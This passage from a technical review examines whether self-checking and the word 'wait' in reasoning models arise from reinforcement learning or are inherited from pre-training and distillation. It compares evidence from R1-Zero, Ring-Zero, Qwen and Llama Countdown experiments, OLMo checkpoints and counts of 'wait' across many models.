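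DeepSeek also writes that the large amount of mathematics and code in the pre-training text exposed the base model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". It infers this from the subject matter, so the phrase most likely refers to worked solutions and technical discussions rather than the output of reasoning models. In its account, this exposure let the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then picked out and improved the good ones. This claim is more modest than the paper's statement that reflection and verification "appeared to emerge organically" during training, and it is close to the view that reinforcement learning amplifies habits learned in pre-training.

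R1-Zero's traces therefore look like a mixture of independent emergence and shared inheritance, and distillation from another reasoning model probably contributed little. The base model already produced some reflection, and the reward, perhaps helped by chance, appears to have multiplied it. This run doesn't show whether the reward would have produced the same habits in a base model that lacked them.

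### Zero-RL on Qwen models

DeepSeek also applied zero-RL to the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The trained model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, close to the 50.0% of Qwen's own QwQ preview. DeepSeek compared the models' test scores but did not compare their habits with the base model's, so the run adds little evidence about where checking came from.

Most outside attempts to replicate R1-Zero also used Qwen2.5 models. An earlier pilot study by several members of Liu's team argued that these replications might show no true "aha moment", because their base models already used self-reflective language. Liu and colleagues then found another reason to doubt that Qwen2.5 models were a clean starting point.

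A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question by adding more questions, or by carrying on as though writing a web page, instead of answering. DeepSeek-V3-Base often did this when given a bare question, and was the least likely to answer of the models tested. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained them on questions joined to their answers, which would make them similar to models that had already had supervised fine-tuning. They note that Qwen's developers used data from chat models when pre-training the mathematical version, Qwen2.5-Math.

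The choice of prompt can then make reinforcement learning look more powerful than it was. These are the average scores of two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics tests, before any reinforcement learning:

| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

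With a suitable set of training questions, reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to about 40% whichever prompt it used. That is a gain of 32 percentage points over its starting score with R1-Zero's template, but only 7 over its starting score on the bare question. Most of the 32-point gain comes from the model recovering an ability that the unfamiliar template had suppressed.

The same problem could affect measurements of checking. If an unsuitable prompt stops a base model from solving problems properly, it will probably also reduce how often the model checks its work. Part of a later rise in checking would then be recovery from the effect of the prompt. To measure a base model's starting rate, researchers should try several prompts and report both the highest rate and the rate under the training prompt.

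In another run, Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model on simple school mathematics, using Qwen's own template. Its accuracy on much harder competition problems nearly doubled. The easy questions are unlikely to have taught the model the methods it needed for these problems, so Liu and colleagues conclude that training reinforced sound reasoning the model already had.

### A run with a trillion parameters

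The largest run of this kind started from Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a model with one trillion parameters. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers from Ant Group and Renmin University of China, makes a broader claim for emergence than DeepSeek's.

Five behaviours reportedly arose without human examples: self-verification, exploring several approaches in parallel, numbered and titled steps, a human-sounding tone, and giving up early when space seems to be running out.

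The first stage of training resembled the R1-Zero run, with the same number of attempts at each question and the same two-part reward. The length limit started at about 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. Training also gave extra weight to tokens to which the base model assigned low probability, because Tang and colleagues believed these included the tokens needed for reasoning. After this stage the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024.

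Tang and colleagues then collected the model's shortest correct traces, had the model remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened traces before more reinforcement learning. The traces came from their own model, so this was not distillation from another developer's model. In later stages a Qwen model graded the answers, but it supplied only right-or-wrong verdicts.

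The evidence for the five behaviours consists of sample traces. In one, the model calculates how much liquid a partly filled cylindrical tank holds. It compares its result with a standard formula, writes "Wait", rechecks an earlier integration, and finds that all its methods agree. In another, it writes "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here". The model used "Wait", a familiar marker in R1's traces, although Tang and colleagues had not fine-tuned it on any other developer's traces.

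They suspect that the human-sounding tone came from internet forums and other records of people thinking aloud in the pre-training text. The traces offer some support. In the tank problem, the model writes "Looking up similar problems", although the training that Tang and colleagues describe included no search tool. The phrase may help the model recall a formula, but it makes most sense as something people write when they actually look things up. Like the "awkward silence" in DeepSeek-V3-Base's response, it suggests vocabulary inherited from pre-training.

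Tang and colleagues apparently did not measure how often Ling-2.5-1T-Base already checked its work or wrote "wait". They describe it as lacking initial reasoning ability, but DeepSeek-V3-Base might have seemed to lack reflection too until Liu and colleagues looked for it. The runs compare as follows:

| Run | Starting model | What appeared | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | More reflective words; "wait" rose from nearly absent | Reflection counted later by Liu and colleagues; "wait" nearly absent early in DeepSeek's own count |
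| DeepSeek's run on Qwen | Qwen2.5-32B | Higher test scores | Not reported |
| Open copies of R1-Zero | Mostly Qwen2.5 | Longer responses and higher scores | Reflection already present in Qwen2.5 models |
| Ring-Zero, one trillion parameters | Ling-2.5-1T-Base | Five behaviours, shown in sample traces | Apparently not measured |
| Ring-Zero, 104 billion parameters | Ling-2.5-flash-Base | Checking, with the help of an extra reward | Apparently not measured |

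Ring-Zero is also weaker evidence against copying than R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base's knowledge cutoff was before o1's release, but Ling-2.5 is newer than R1, whose traces anyone could collect and repost from January 2025. Its pre-training text may therefore include such traces, even though the later training left them out. The "Wait" in these samples could come from human writing, from R1, or from both.

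The last row of the table is evidence against the view that the reward is enough. Tang and colleagues found that the smaller model needed a hand-designed reward to guide it towards self-verification and structured steps. They attribute the difference to scale, since the trillion-parameter model needed no such help. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because Gandhi and colleagues found frequent verification in a Qwen model far smaller than either. A base model's pretraining data probably matters as well as its size.

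Tang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem succeeded. This figure rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They conclude that reinforcement learning first discovers dormant reasoning patterns and then makes the model use them more reliably.

The early rise could happen without any new ability. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts. It has about a 19% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the successful approach ten times more likely, that chance rises to about 87%. A problem could therefore look newly solvable when the base model could already solve it occasionally. The word "dormant" is consistent with this, and the result fits amplification as well as discovery.

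### Longer traces as evidence

Reports of zero-RL often treat longer responses as a sign that the model has learned to reflect. Some of the growth may instead come from the formula used in training. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, commonly divides each response's score by its length:

weight of each token = Aᵢ / (number of tokens in response i)

Here Aᵢ is the score of response i relative to its group. If a wrong response scores −0.6 and has 500 tokens, each token receives a weight of −0.0012. If it has 5,000 tokens, each receives −0.00012, so training discourages each token a tenth as strongly. Dividing by length also gives each token in a correct response a stronger boost when the response is short. The formula therefore favours shorter responses among the correct ones and longer responses among the wrong ones.

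Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by removing the division by length and making a second adjustment. With the standard formula, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The revised formula stopped this excess growth and made wrong responses much shorter. Responses can therefore keep getting longer even when the extra reasoning brings little benefit.

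Their own measurements suggest that this was not the main cause in R1-Zero. If the formula had mainly stretched wrong responses, these should have grown faster than correct ones. But the average wrong response was 1.67 times as long as the average correct one in the base model and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero. This check is rough because the figures leave out responses that hit the length limit, which were probably the longest.

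Tang and colleagues made a similar change and got the opposite result. With the 104-billion-parameter model, dividing by length kept response length constant, while giving every token equal weight made responses grow. This may be because dividing by length shortens correct answers but lengthens wrong ones, so its overall effect depends on how often the model is right. Neither team tested this explanation, and the two teams also used different base models and training methods.

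Both sets of experiments still show that response length depends heavily on technical choices unrelated to checking. Tang and colleagues found that responses grew longer even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on the first try. When they doubled the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, responses became nearly twice as long but earned only slightly more reward. Developers who use similar settings could therefore independently end up with models that are similarly long-winded but no more careful than before.

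The fifth behaviour in Ring-Zero, which Tang and colleagues call "context anxiety", has a clearer link to the reward. In their example, the model tries to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn in. It begins a systematic count, mentions the time it has already spent, and makes "an educated guess" of 20. Because a guess is sometimes right and a response that runs out of space gets no reward, training should favour guessing near the limit at any developer that uses a similar limit and reward. But Tang and colleagues show only one case, and the model may have picked up the habit from human writing, since people sitting exams also run short of time and guess. Training the same model with a much higher limit would help show whether the limit causes the habit.

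## Experiments that change the model before reinforcement learning

Each zero-RL run started from whatever base model the developer had, so it could not show how the same reward would affect a different one. Several teams have made that comparison on small models by keeping the reinforcement learning the same and changing the starting model. They use another model family, fine-tune the model on example traces, or alter the earlier training text. If two starting models differ in only one respect, that difference probably caused any gap between the finished models.

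### The same reward on Qwen and Llama

Gandhi and colleagues used Countdown. A typical problem is to combine the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The arithmetic is easy but the right combination is hard to find, so it helps to test combinations and drop the ones that fail. The team trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with identical settings. A correct answer earned 1 point and correct formatting earned 0.1.

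Qwen and Llama both scored poorly at first. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb, reaching about 60% by the end, while Llama finished at about 30%. GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviours in the traces: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (splitting a problem into smaller ones) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Verification and backtracking became more common in Qwen's traces as its accuracy improved, while all four behaviours remained rare in Llama's.

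Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already showed more of these habits than even Llama-3.1-70B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. The larger Llama showed them more than the smaller one overall, but it still seldom backtracked.

This is evidence against the simplest form of independent emergence. Two developers could use the same reward on the same problems and still end up with one model that checks its work and one that rarely does. The result does not prove that the reward could never have produced the habits in Llama. According to the published settings, the run covered about 256,000 attempts, roughly a twentieth as many as in the R1-Zero run, and responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. A habit that appears once in 100,000 attempts would have come up only two or three times.

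Qwen's head start can't have come from R1's traces, because the Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, four months before R1. The habits may have come from human writing, or from the chat-model output that Liu and colleagues suspect was in Qwen's training data.

### Priming with example traces

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides their reasoning habits, so Gandhi and colleagues next changed Llama. They had Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet solve Countdown problems using specified behaviours and no others. They then fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 of the resulting traces before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. One set of traces showed all four behaviours, and others showed backtracking alone or with one other behaviour. Two control sets contained no reasoning, one with empty traces and the other with placeholder tokens matched in length to the traces with all four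 behaviours.

| Change to Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning | Countdown result afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty traces, or placeholder tokens | About 30–35% |
| Traces with all four behaviours | Similar to Qwen's 60%, or better |
| The same behaviours, but only wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| 8.3 million tokens of text rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
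| 8.3 million tokens of text with few of them | Limited improvement |

The placeholder result shows that longer responses alone do not help. Priming with empty traces even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it would otherwise have used.

Claude often failed to solve the puzzles, but traces in which it used the right behaviours and got the wrong answer prepared Llama for reinforcement learning as well as correct traces did. This result matters most for distillation because it shows that Llama was learning a way of working from Claude rather than solutions. Reinforcement learning then taught Llama to use that way of working successfully. A teacher can pass on its habits even when it is bad at the task, so traces of uneven quality that a developer collects from the web might pass on habits too.

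In the models primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. But subgoal setting persisted when the priming traces paired it only with backtracking, and so did backward chaining. A copied habit may therefore disappear during later reinforcement learning, as a fine-tuned marker did in an experiment by Kou and colleagues.

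The right amount of backtracking in the fine-tuning examples seems to depend on the task. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, review work showing that problems with more possibilities to search needed examples with more backtracking. The same work found that long traces with frequent backtracking made the later reinforcement learning more stable.

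Priming on Claude's traces is small-scale distillation, but the examples don't have to come from another model. *SkillFactory* describes a method that rearranges a model's own samples into training examples of skills such as verification and backtracking, then fine-tunes the model on them before reinforcement learning. A developer could use this method to prepare a model like Llama without using another model's traces.

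The last two rows of the table come from a test of whether pre-training text could have the same effect as priming. Gandhi and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B to sort OpenWebMath documents into those that showed the behaviours and those that showed almost none, then to rewrite each document as a question, a line of thought and an answer. They trained Llama on one collection or the other before reinforcement learning, and it matched Qwen only when trained on the collection rich in the behaviours.

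This supports shared inheritance, but it is weaker evidence about human writing than it first appears. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the final text, with the thoughts in the first person. Its instructions for the richer collection required those thoughts to contain the behaviours, while its instructions for the control collection did not require them. So Llama learned partly from another model's portrayal of a person thinking. Training on the original documents would be a cleaner test.

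### Reasoning that resembles a conversation

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models work by simulating a discussion between several viewpoints. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for formatting. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to count four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting to another approach, disagreeing with an earlier statement, and reconciling conflicting views.

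Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps, close to what Gandhi and colleagues had obtained with the same model. Questions and answers became more common first, followed by shifts of approach and disagreements. Verification and backtracking also increased, but reconciliation barely did. Shifts declined again after about step 160, as fewer became necessary. At step 40 the model worked through combinations mechanically. By step 120 it was writing "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers".

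The model had no example traces to copy in this run, so the rise supports independent emergence in the limited sense that a reward for answers can make these habits common without a demonstration. But Qwen-2.5-3B already verified and backtracked before training. The conversational labels also overlap with ordinary checking. Kim and colleagues give "Wait, that can't be right..." as an example of disagreement, and trying something and noting the result can count as a question and answer. So part of the rise in conversation is probably the same rise in checking that the earlier study found.

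The second half of the experiment tested priming. Before reinforcement learning, some models trained on 500 dialogues between two, three or four invented characters, and others on single-voice solutions to the same problems. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct generated both sets, and every solution was correct.

| Model | Step of reinforcement learning | Accuracy after dialogue priming | Accuracy after monologue priming |
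|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | About 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | About 18% |

For Qwen, dialogue priming mainly saved time, because the unprimed model eventually caught up. For Llama, the gap between the dialogue-primed and monologue-primed models widened as training went on. Priming a behavior seems to matter most when the base model shows little of it. Models primed on Countdown dialogues also improved faster than unprimed models on a different task, telling true political headlines from false ones.

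Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage to the conversational structure, but their sample traces suggest that it may come from showing failed attempts and recovery. In the sample dialogue, one character reaches 20 and notes that the target is 32, and the other replies, "Wait, let me recalculate". The sample monologue goes directly to a correct combination and then confirms it. If these samples are typical, only the dialogues demonstrated recovery from failed attempts. Monologues with failed attempts might then work just as well, as the priming results of Gandhi and colleagues would suggest. Priming a third group of models on such monologues would test this.

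In a separate experiment, the team tested whether expressing surprise can itself lead a model to check its work. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, they identified a feature, a pattern in the network's activity, that responds to words such as "Oh!". Amplifying this feature while the model worked raised its Countdown accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and added an average of about six verifications and one backtrack to each trace. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

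This result gives some support to the idea that a reward could favour certain interjections because of what follows them. But the model had learned from R1's traces, where surprise and checking often occur together, so it may have copied the connection. The result also fits the finding that blocking marker words has a small effect, since a model that can't write "wait" may still check its work in other words.

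### Which inherited pattern wins

Researchers outside Qwen and Meta do not know exactly what data the two groups used to pre-train their models. For *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Meterez and colleagues avoided this problem by pre-training their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They used ordinary mathematical documents and solved problems from up to three collections, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM contains programs written by GPT-3.5, OpenMathInstruct1 contains programs written by Mixtral in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains prose solutions written by a large Llama model. The team then applied reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers.

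With each mixture, one format took over, often within the first pass through the problems. In the main example, this shift coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model let some solutions in another format survive. The winner was not always the format that the model used most at first, or the most accurate one:

| Model and solved problems in pre-training | Winning format | Most common at the start? | Most accurate at the start? |
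|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters; TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | No, 28% against 62% | Yes |
| 150 million parameters; TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| 1 billion parameters; all three collections | Prose | No | No |

If training only reweighted responses with fixed success rates, the more accurate format would become more common each round, but the second and third rows don't fit this pattern. Success rates may change during training, so a format that starts out less accurate could improve faster and overtake the others. For the larger model, Zhao and colleagues point to its greater capacity to answer correctly in natural language.

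Reinforcement learning selected a pattern here rather than creating one, because all three formats were already in the models' pre-training data. Those formats came from other models' writing. A developer whose pre-training data contains such writing could run reinforcement learning without any example traces and still end up with a model that writes like GPT-3.5. The model would have copied the format from its pre-training data, and the reward would have made that format dominant.

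One model trained only on TinyGSM before reinforcement learning used a mixture of quotation marks in the descriptions at the top of its programs. After reinforcement learning, it used only one kind, even though the choice doesn't affect the answer. One marker could displace another in a model's traces in the same way, without being more useful.

### How large the seed has to be

*OctoThinker* also reports that Llama responded badly to reinforcement learning. When trained on mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B typically answered immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Under the same training, Qwen2.5-3B wrote coherent solutions that gradually grew longer. *OctoThinker* then tested whether giving Llama models more mid-training would close the gap.

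First, the models trained on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages. They then trained on another 20 billion tokens in one of three mixtures. The "long" mixture took 30% of its tokens from reasoning traces, half from Hugging Face's Open R1 collection and half from a collection called AM-DeepSeek-Distilled-40M. The "short" mixture used brief worked solutions instead, and the "hybrid" mixture used both kinds. These are the average scores of the 3-billion-parameter models on four main tests before reinforcement learning:

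| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original Llama | 10.6% |
| After the first 200 billion tokens | 21.7% |
| Long mixture | 23.5% |
| Short mixture | 25.5% |
| Hybrid mixture | 27.3% |

The long mixture was the weakest of the three at this point, but after reinforcement learning it produced the best model, which matched Qwen2.5-3B. The traces seem to have prepared the model for later training more than they improved its immediate scores. In smaller trial runs, long traces brought large gains but sometimes caused sudden jumps in response length and drops in accuracy.

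The traces probably contributed only modestly, because the models trained on the other two mixtures finished only slightly behind. The short mixture contained neither collection of long traces, so most of the improvement must have come from other mathematical text. The *OctoThinker* experiments also compared scores and response lengths, not how often the models checked their work. They show that training on different text beforehand can make reinforcement learning work much better. They don't show whether Llama acquired Qwen's habits, or whether the reward selected those habits or created them.

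The two mid-training stages used more than 25,000 times as many tokens as Gandhi and colleagues, who used 8.3 million to bring Llama level with Qwen on Countdown. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because Countdown requires simple arithmetic and repeated attempts, while competition problems also require mathematical knowledge.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured more directly how little earlier exposure is enough. They trained models with 100 million parameters on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. The number of operations set each problem's difficulty, and its wording came from a story setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a response as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

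In one experiment, pre-training covered problems of every difficulty in one story setting but only the easiest problems, with two operations, in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, on problems with up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. At 1%, they succeeded even on the longest problems, and the share of problems they could solve at least once in 128 attempts rose by up to 60%.

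Zhang and colleagues also found that, on problems with up to ten operations, correct solutions in the second setting mostly copied the structure of solutions in the first. On longer problems, more of the solutions had new structures, especially when pre-training had included enough of the second setting. This is the best evidence in these experiments that reinforcement learning can create a pattern, although it built the new structures from simple steps the model already knew. Backtracking could likewise arise as a new combination of familiar steps.

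The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. When models had been pre-trained on problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning on problems in that range made them more reliable but did not let them solve new problems. Reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, did let them solve new ones, and increased the share solved within 128 attempts by up to 42%. Developers who train on very different problems may therefore get different results from the same base model.

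With the same total computing budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Developers therefore have a practical reason to put reasoning examples into mid-training, and outsiders can easily mistake the effects of those examples for habits that emerged during reinforcement learning. The 1% threshold is not a measure of how much backtracking text a model needs, because the solutions in these experiments go straight from the first step to the answer, with no failed attempts.

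### Small models, narrow tasks and automatic labels

The models trained with reinforcement learning in these experiments had at most about 3 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1-Zero. Size may change the outcome, since the winning format differed between the two sizes that Zhao and colleagues trained, and the smaller of the two Ring-Zero models needed an extra reward to develop checking. A large base model may already have habits that researchers have to add to a small one.

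The tasks are also narrow. Countdown involves so much trial and error that it probably favours backtracking more than most problems do. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to depend on the task, and say it is still an open question which ones help in coding, games and creative writing.

Language models also assigned the behaviour labels. Kim and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro's labels with a human rater's on 80 traces. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.98 for verification and 0.92 for backtracking, but only 0.56 for subgoal setting and 0.58 for backward chaining. Gandhi and colleagues used a different judge, but if it had similar weaknesses, the increases they found in verification and backtracking are more reliable than the decreases they found in the other two behaviours. Even the increases should be treated with caution, because two judges in Kou and colleagues'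 test reported opposite trends for the same sentences.

Explanations of why priming worked depend on these labels, but the Countdown scores do not. Claude's instructions specified which behaviours to use, but its traces could also have differed in other ways, such as the number of combinations tried. There is therefore stronger evidence that example traces can change what reinforcement learning achieves than that any single behaviour was responsible.

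## Tracing checking and the word "wait" through open training histories

Most developers publish only a finished model, so outsiders can't see when it picked up a habit. A few also release checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. From these checkpoints, one team found that models start to correct faulty reasoning early in pre-training, and another found that the word "wait" usually becomes common later, when developers add reasoning traces to the training data.

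### Self-correction during pre-training

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The checkpoints had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and had been trained on between 38 billion and 6 trillion tokens. All came from pre-training, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

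Because reflection is rare in ordinary test responses, the team supplied mistakes for the models to correct. For school mathematics problems, they had DeepSeek-V3 turn each correct solution into a short program, put an error into it, and turn it back into prose. The error might be a wrong starting quantity, an altered sum, a missing step or an unnecessary one. The team kept the versions that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait," at the end, and let the checkpoint continue. With similar material on programming, logic and trivia, they had six test sets.

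In one problem, Mark buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The faulty solution calculates $80 for the radiator and $150 for the labour, then gives the total as $80. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, less than a tenth of the way through pre-training, continued it with "80 is not the answer. What did I do wrong?" It then added the mechanic's fee and reached the right total of $230.

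This is explicit reflection, in which the model acknowledges the error. Shah and colleagues also count implicit reflection, in which the model reaches the right answer without mentioning an error. In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and test set, the checkpoint showed either kind at least once. This standard is very easy to meet, because each test set has hundreds or thousands of questions and a lucky guess would be enough, especially on the logic questions that have only two possible answers.

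The trends over training are better evidence. On a cleaned-up set of the school problems, the rate of explicit reflection rose with the logarithm of pre-training compute, with a correlation of 0.85. The share of problems solved with explicit reflection also rose, with a correlation of 0.86, while the share solved without it showed no trend. With more pre-training, the models recovered from more of the planted errors by acknowledging them. DeepSeek-V3 classified which responses contained an acknowledgement. Compared with human labels, it was right in at least 95% of the cases it flagged but missed 24% to 39% of the true ones, so the real rates are probably higher.

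The models had more trouble correcting their own mistakes. The team used wrong answers from the checkpoints themselves and kept only the questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong. The models made at least one correction in 154 of the 240 combinations. On the cleaned-up school problems, they commented on errors more often as compute increased (a correlation of 0.75), but their accuracy improved much less consistently (0.32). A model can apparently learn to point out an error well before it can correct it.

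To find out how much the added word contributed, Shah and colleagues compared three endings for the faulty solution: nothing, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". With no added words, later checkpoints still recovered more often than earlier ones, usually without mentioning the error. The results with "Wait," followed a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × A + (1 − e) × B

Here e is the share of responses that explicitly reflect after "Wait,", A is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and B is the rate of implicit recovery with nothing added. If e were 40%, A 50% and B 10%, the accuracy with "Wait," would be 26%. "Wait," therefore helped to the extent that it led the model to look for an error. When the model looked, it performed about as well as it did after "Wait, I made a mistake".

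These results concern how a model responds to an interruption written by someone else, so they don't show that it would interrupt itself. In a separate test, the checkpoints assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the right one after reading faulty reasoning, though the gap narrowed with training and almost closed in some of the largest checkpoints. Without an interruption, these base models would probably have followed many of the faulty solutions to the end.

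The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 came out in November 2024, two months before R1, so they can't have learned to correct errors from R1's traces. Shah and colleagues were surprised to find so much explicit reflection in models trained on ordinary web data, and they leave open which parts of that data encourage it. This supports shared inheritance of the behaviour, but not of the word "wait". The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens when solving problems, and it stopped writing the word after the developers turned it into a chat model.

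### Counting "wait" in 120 models

That count comes from Kou and colleagues, whose preprint of October 2026 covers 120 released or final models. They sampled solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and matched every spelling of "wait" by fixed rules, so the counts don't depend on a judge. They count a training run as introducing the word if the rate starts below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, ends at 0.05 or above, and rises by more than sampling error could explain.

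Eighteen zero-RL runs started from a base below the threshold. In 17 of them the word stayed below it, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Three models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, show the contrast clearly:

| Model | Training after the base model | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91.4% | Below 0.01 |
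| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Cold start, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. It solves these problems as well as the other two models, so a model doesn't need "wait" to be good at competition mathematics. It may still check its work in other ways. Kou and colleagues looked for substitutes at the start of sentences in their own zero-RL runs on Qwen2.5-Math models. They found almost no "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check", and nearly all the listed openers they did find were "however". Their search would have missed phrases outside the list and any checking the model did without announcing it.

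The median gain in accuracy overstates what the models learned. Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt but 35.8% and 50.4% in two other set-ups, so part of its improvement only made up for an unsuitable prompt. Liu and colleagues found the same effect in smaller Qwen models.

The 18 runs also cover only two model families. Seventeen started from Qwen models, four of them from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base, and one started from Mistral-Small-24B. The largest models had 32 billion parameters. Ring-Zero's trillion-parameter model wrote "Wait" without fine-tuning on another developer's traces, so it may be a counterexample at larger scale, but how often its base model wrote the word is apparently unknown.

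Longer runs might also produce different results. Kou and colleagues trained their own models for 400 steps. In R1-Zero's output, "wait" was nearly absent for the first 4,000 steps and surged only after step 8,000, so the two findings are compatible.

Even so, the short runs give some indication of what the reward reinforces. The Qwen2.5-Math base model with 7 billion parameters wrote "wait" very occasionally, so training had at least a few instances to reinforce. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy had risen from 16.9% to 76.0%, but it did not write the word once in 967,101 tokens.

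General-Reasoner on Qwen3-4B-Base is the one run that introduced "wait", at 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the rate in the Qwen model distilled from R1. Repeated tests with other settings and random seeds gave rates between 0.14 and 0.37, so the result is not a sampling accident. The model used the word for real corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." But the same recipe on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base ended at 0.04, just below the threshold. When Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to Qwen3-4B-Base, the rate rose briefly from 0.02 to 0.08 and then fell back to 0.03. Neither the base model nor the recipe alone explains the exception, and with one run of each kind, chance may have played a part.

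Fine-tuning on traces had a much more consistent effect. Of 14 models that started from a base without the word and trained on reasoning traces, 13 adopted it, with a median rate of 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. This count uses the threshold of 0.5 given in the preprint's text. One of its tables gives the threshold as 0.05, which would also include the remaining model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, with a rate of 0.2.

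NVIDIA trained that model on responses from R1-0528, a later version of R1. The Nemotron model starts sentences with "but" about 98 times per 1,000 tokens and with "perhaps" about 28 times. Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that students pick up whichever markers their training traces contain. That is plausible, but it assumes R1-0528 rarely wrote "wait" in those traces, and they report no count of the word. If R1-0528 used it often, the Nemotron model would be evidence that students don't always copy a teacher's markers.

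### OLMo-3, MiMo and SmolLM3

Comparisons between finished models leave room for many other differences in training. OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, allows a comparison within one model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three stages behind its base model: pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and a shorter stage that lets the model handle longer texts. They released the data and checkpoints from every stage, which Kou and colleagues then tested alongside two other models whose base already writes "wait":

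| Model and stage | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, end of pre-training | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, finished base | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after RL-Zero | 84.9% | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B, base | 65.8% | 4.95 |
| MiMo-7B, after RL-Zero | 76.4% | 6.62 |
| MiMo-7B, after fine-tuning | 85.6% | 3.77 |
| MiMo-7B, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 6.65 |
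| SmolLM3-3B, base | Not listed | 4.18 |

During OLMo-3's mid-training, the word "wait" became about a hundred times more common. Ettinger and colleagues confirm that they added "thinking traces" to the mid-training data, together with instruction data, to prepare the model for later training. Such traces normally come from existing reasoning models. If these did, OLMo-3 acquired "wait" by distillation before its base model was complete. In that case, its RL-Zero run is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning would do without example traces, even though it counts as zero-RL by the usual definition.

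The traces are the most likely source of "wait", though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Mid-training also added other material on mathematics and code, and before it the model solved almost none of the problems, so it wrote few genuine solutions in which "wait" could appear. But skill at mathematics alone doesn't produce the word, because Qwen2.5 base models solve many of these problems and hardly ever write it. Since the data are public, someone could test whether the traces were responsible by repeating mid-training without them.

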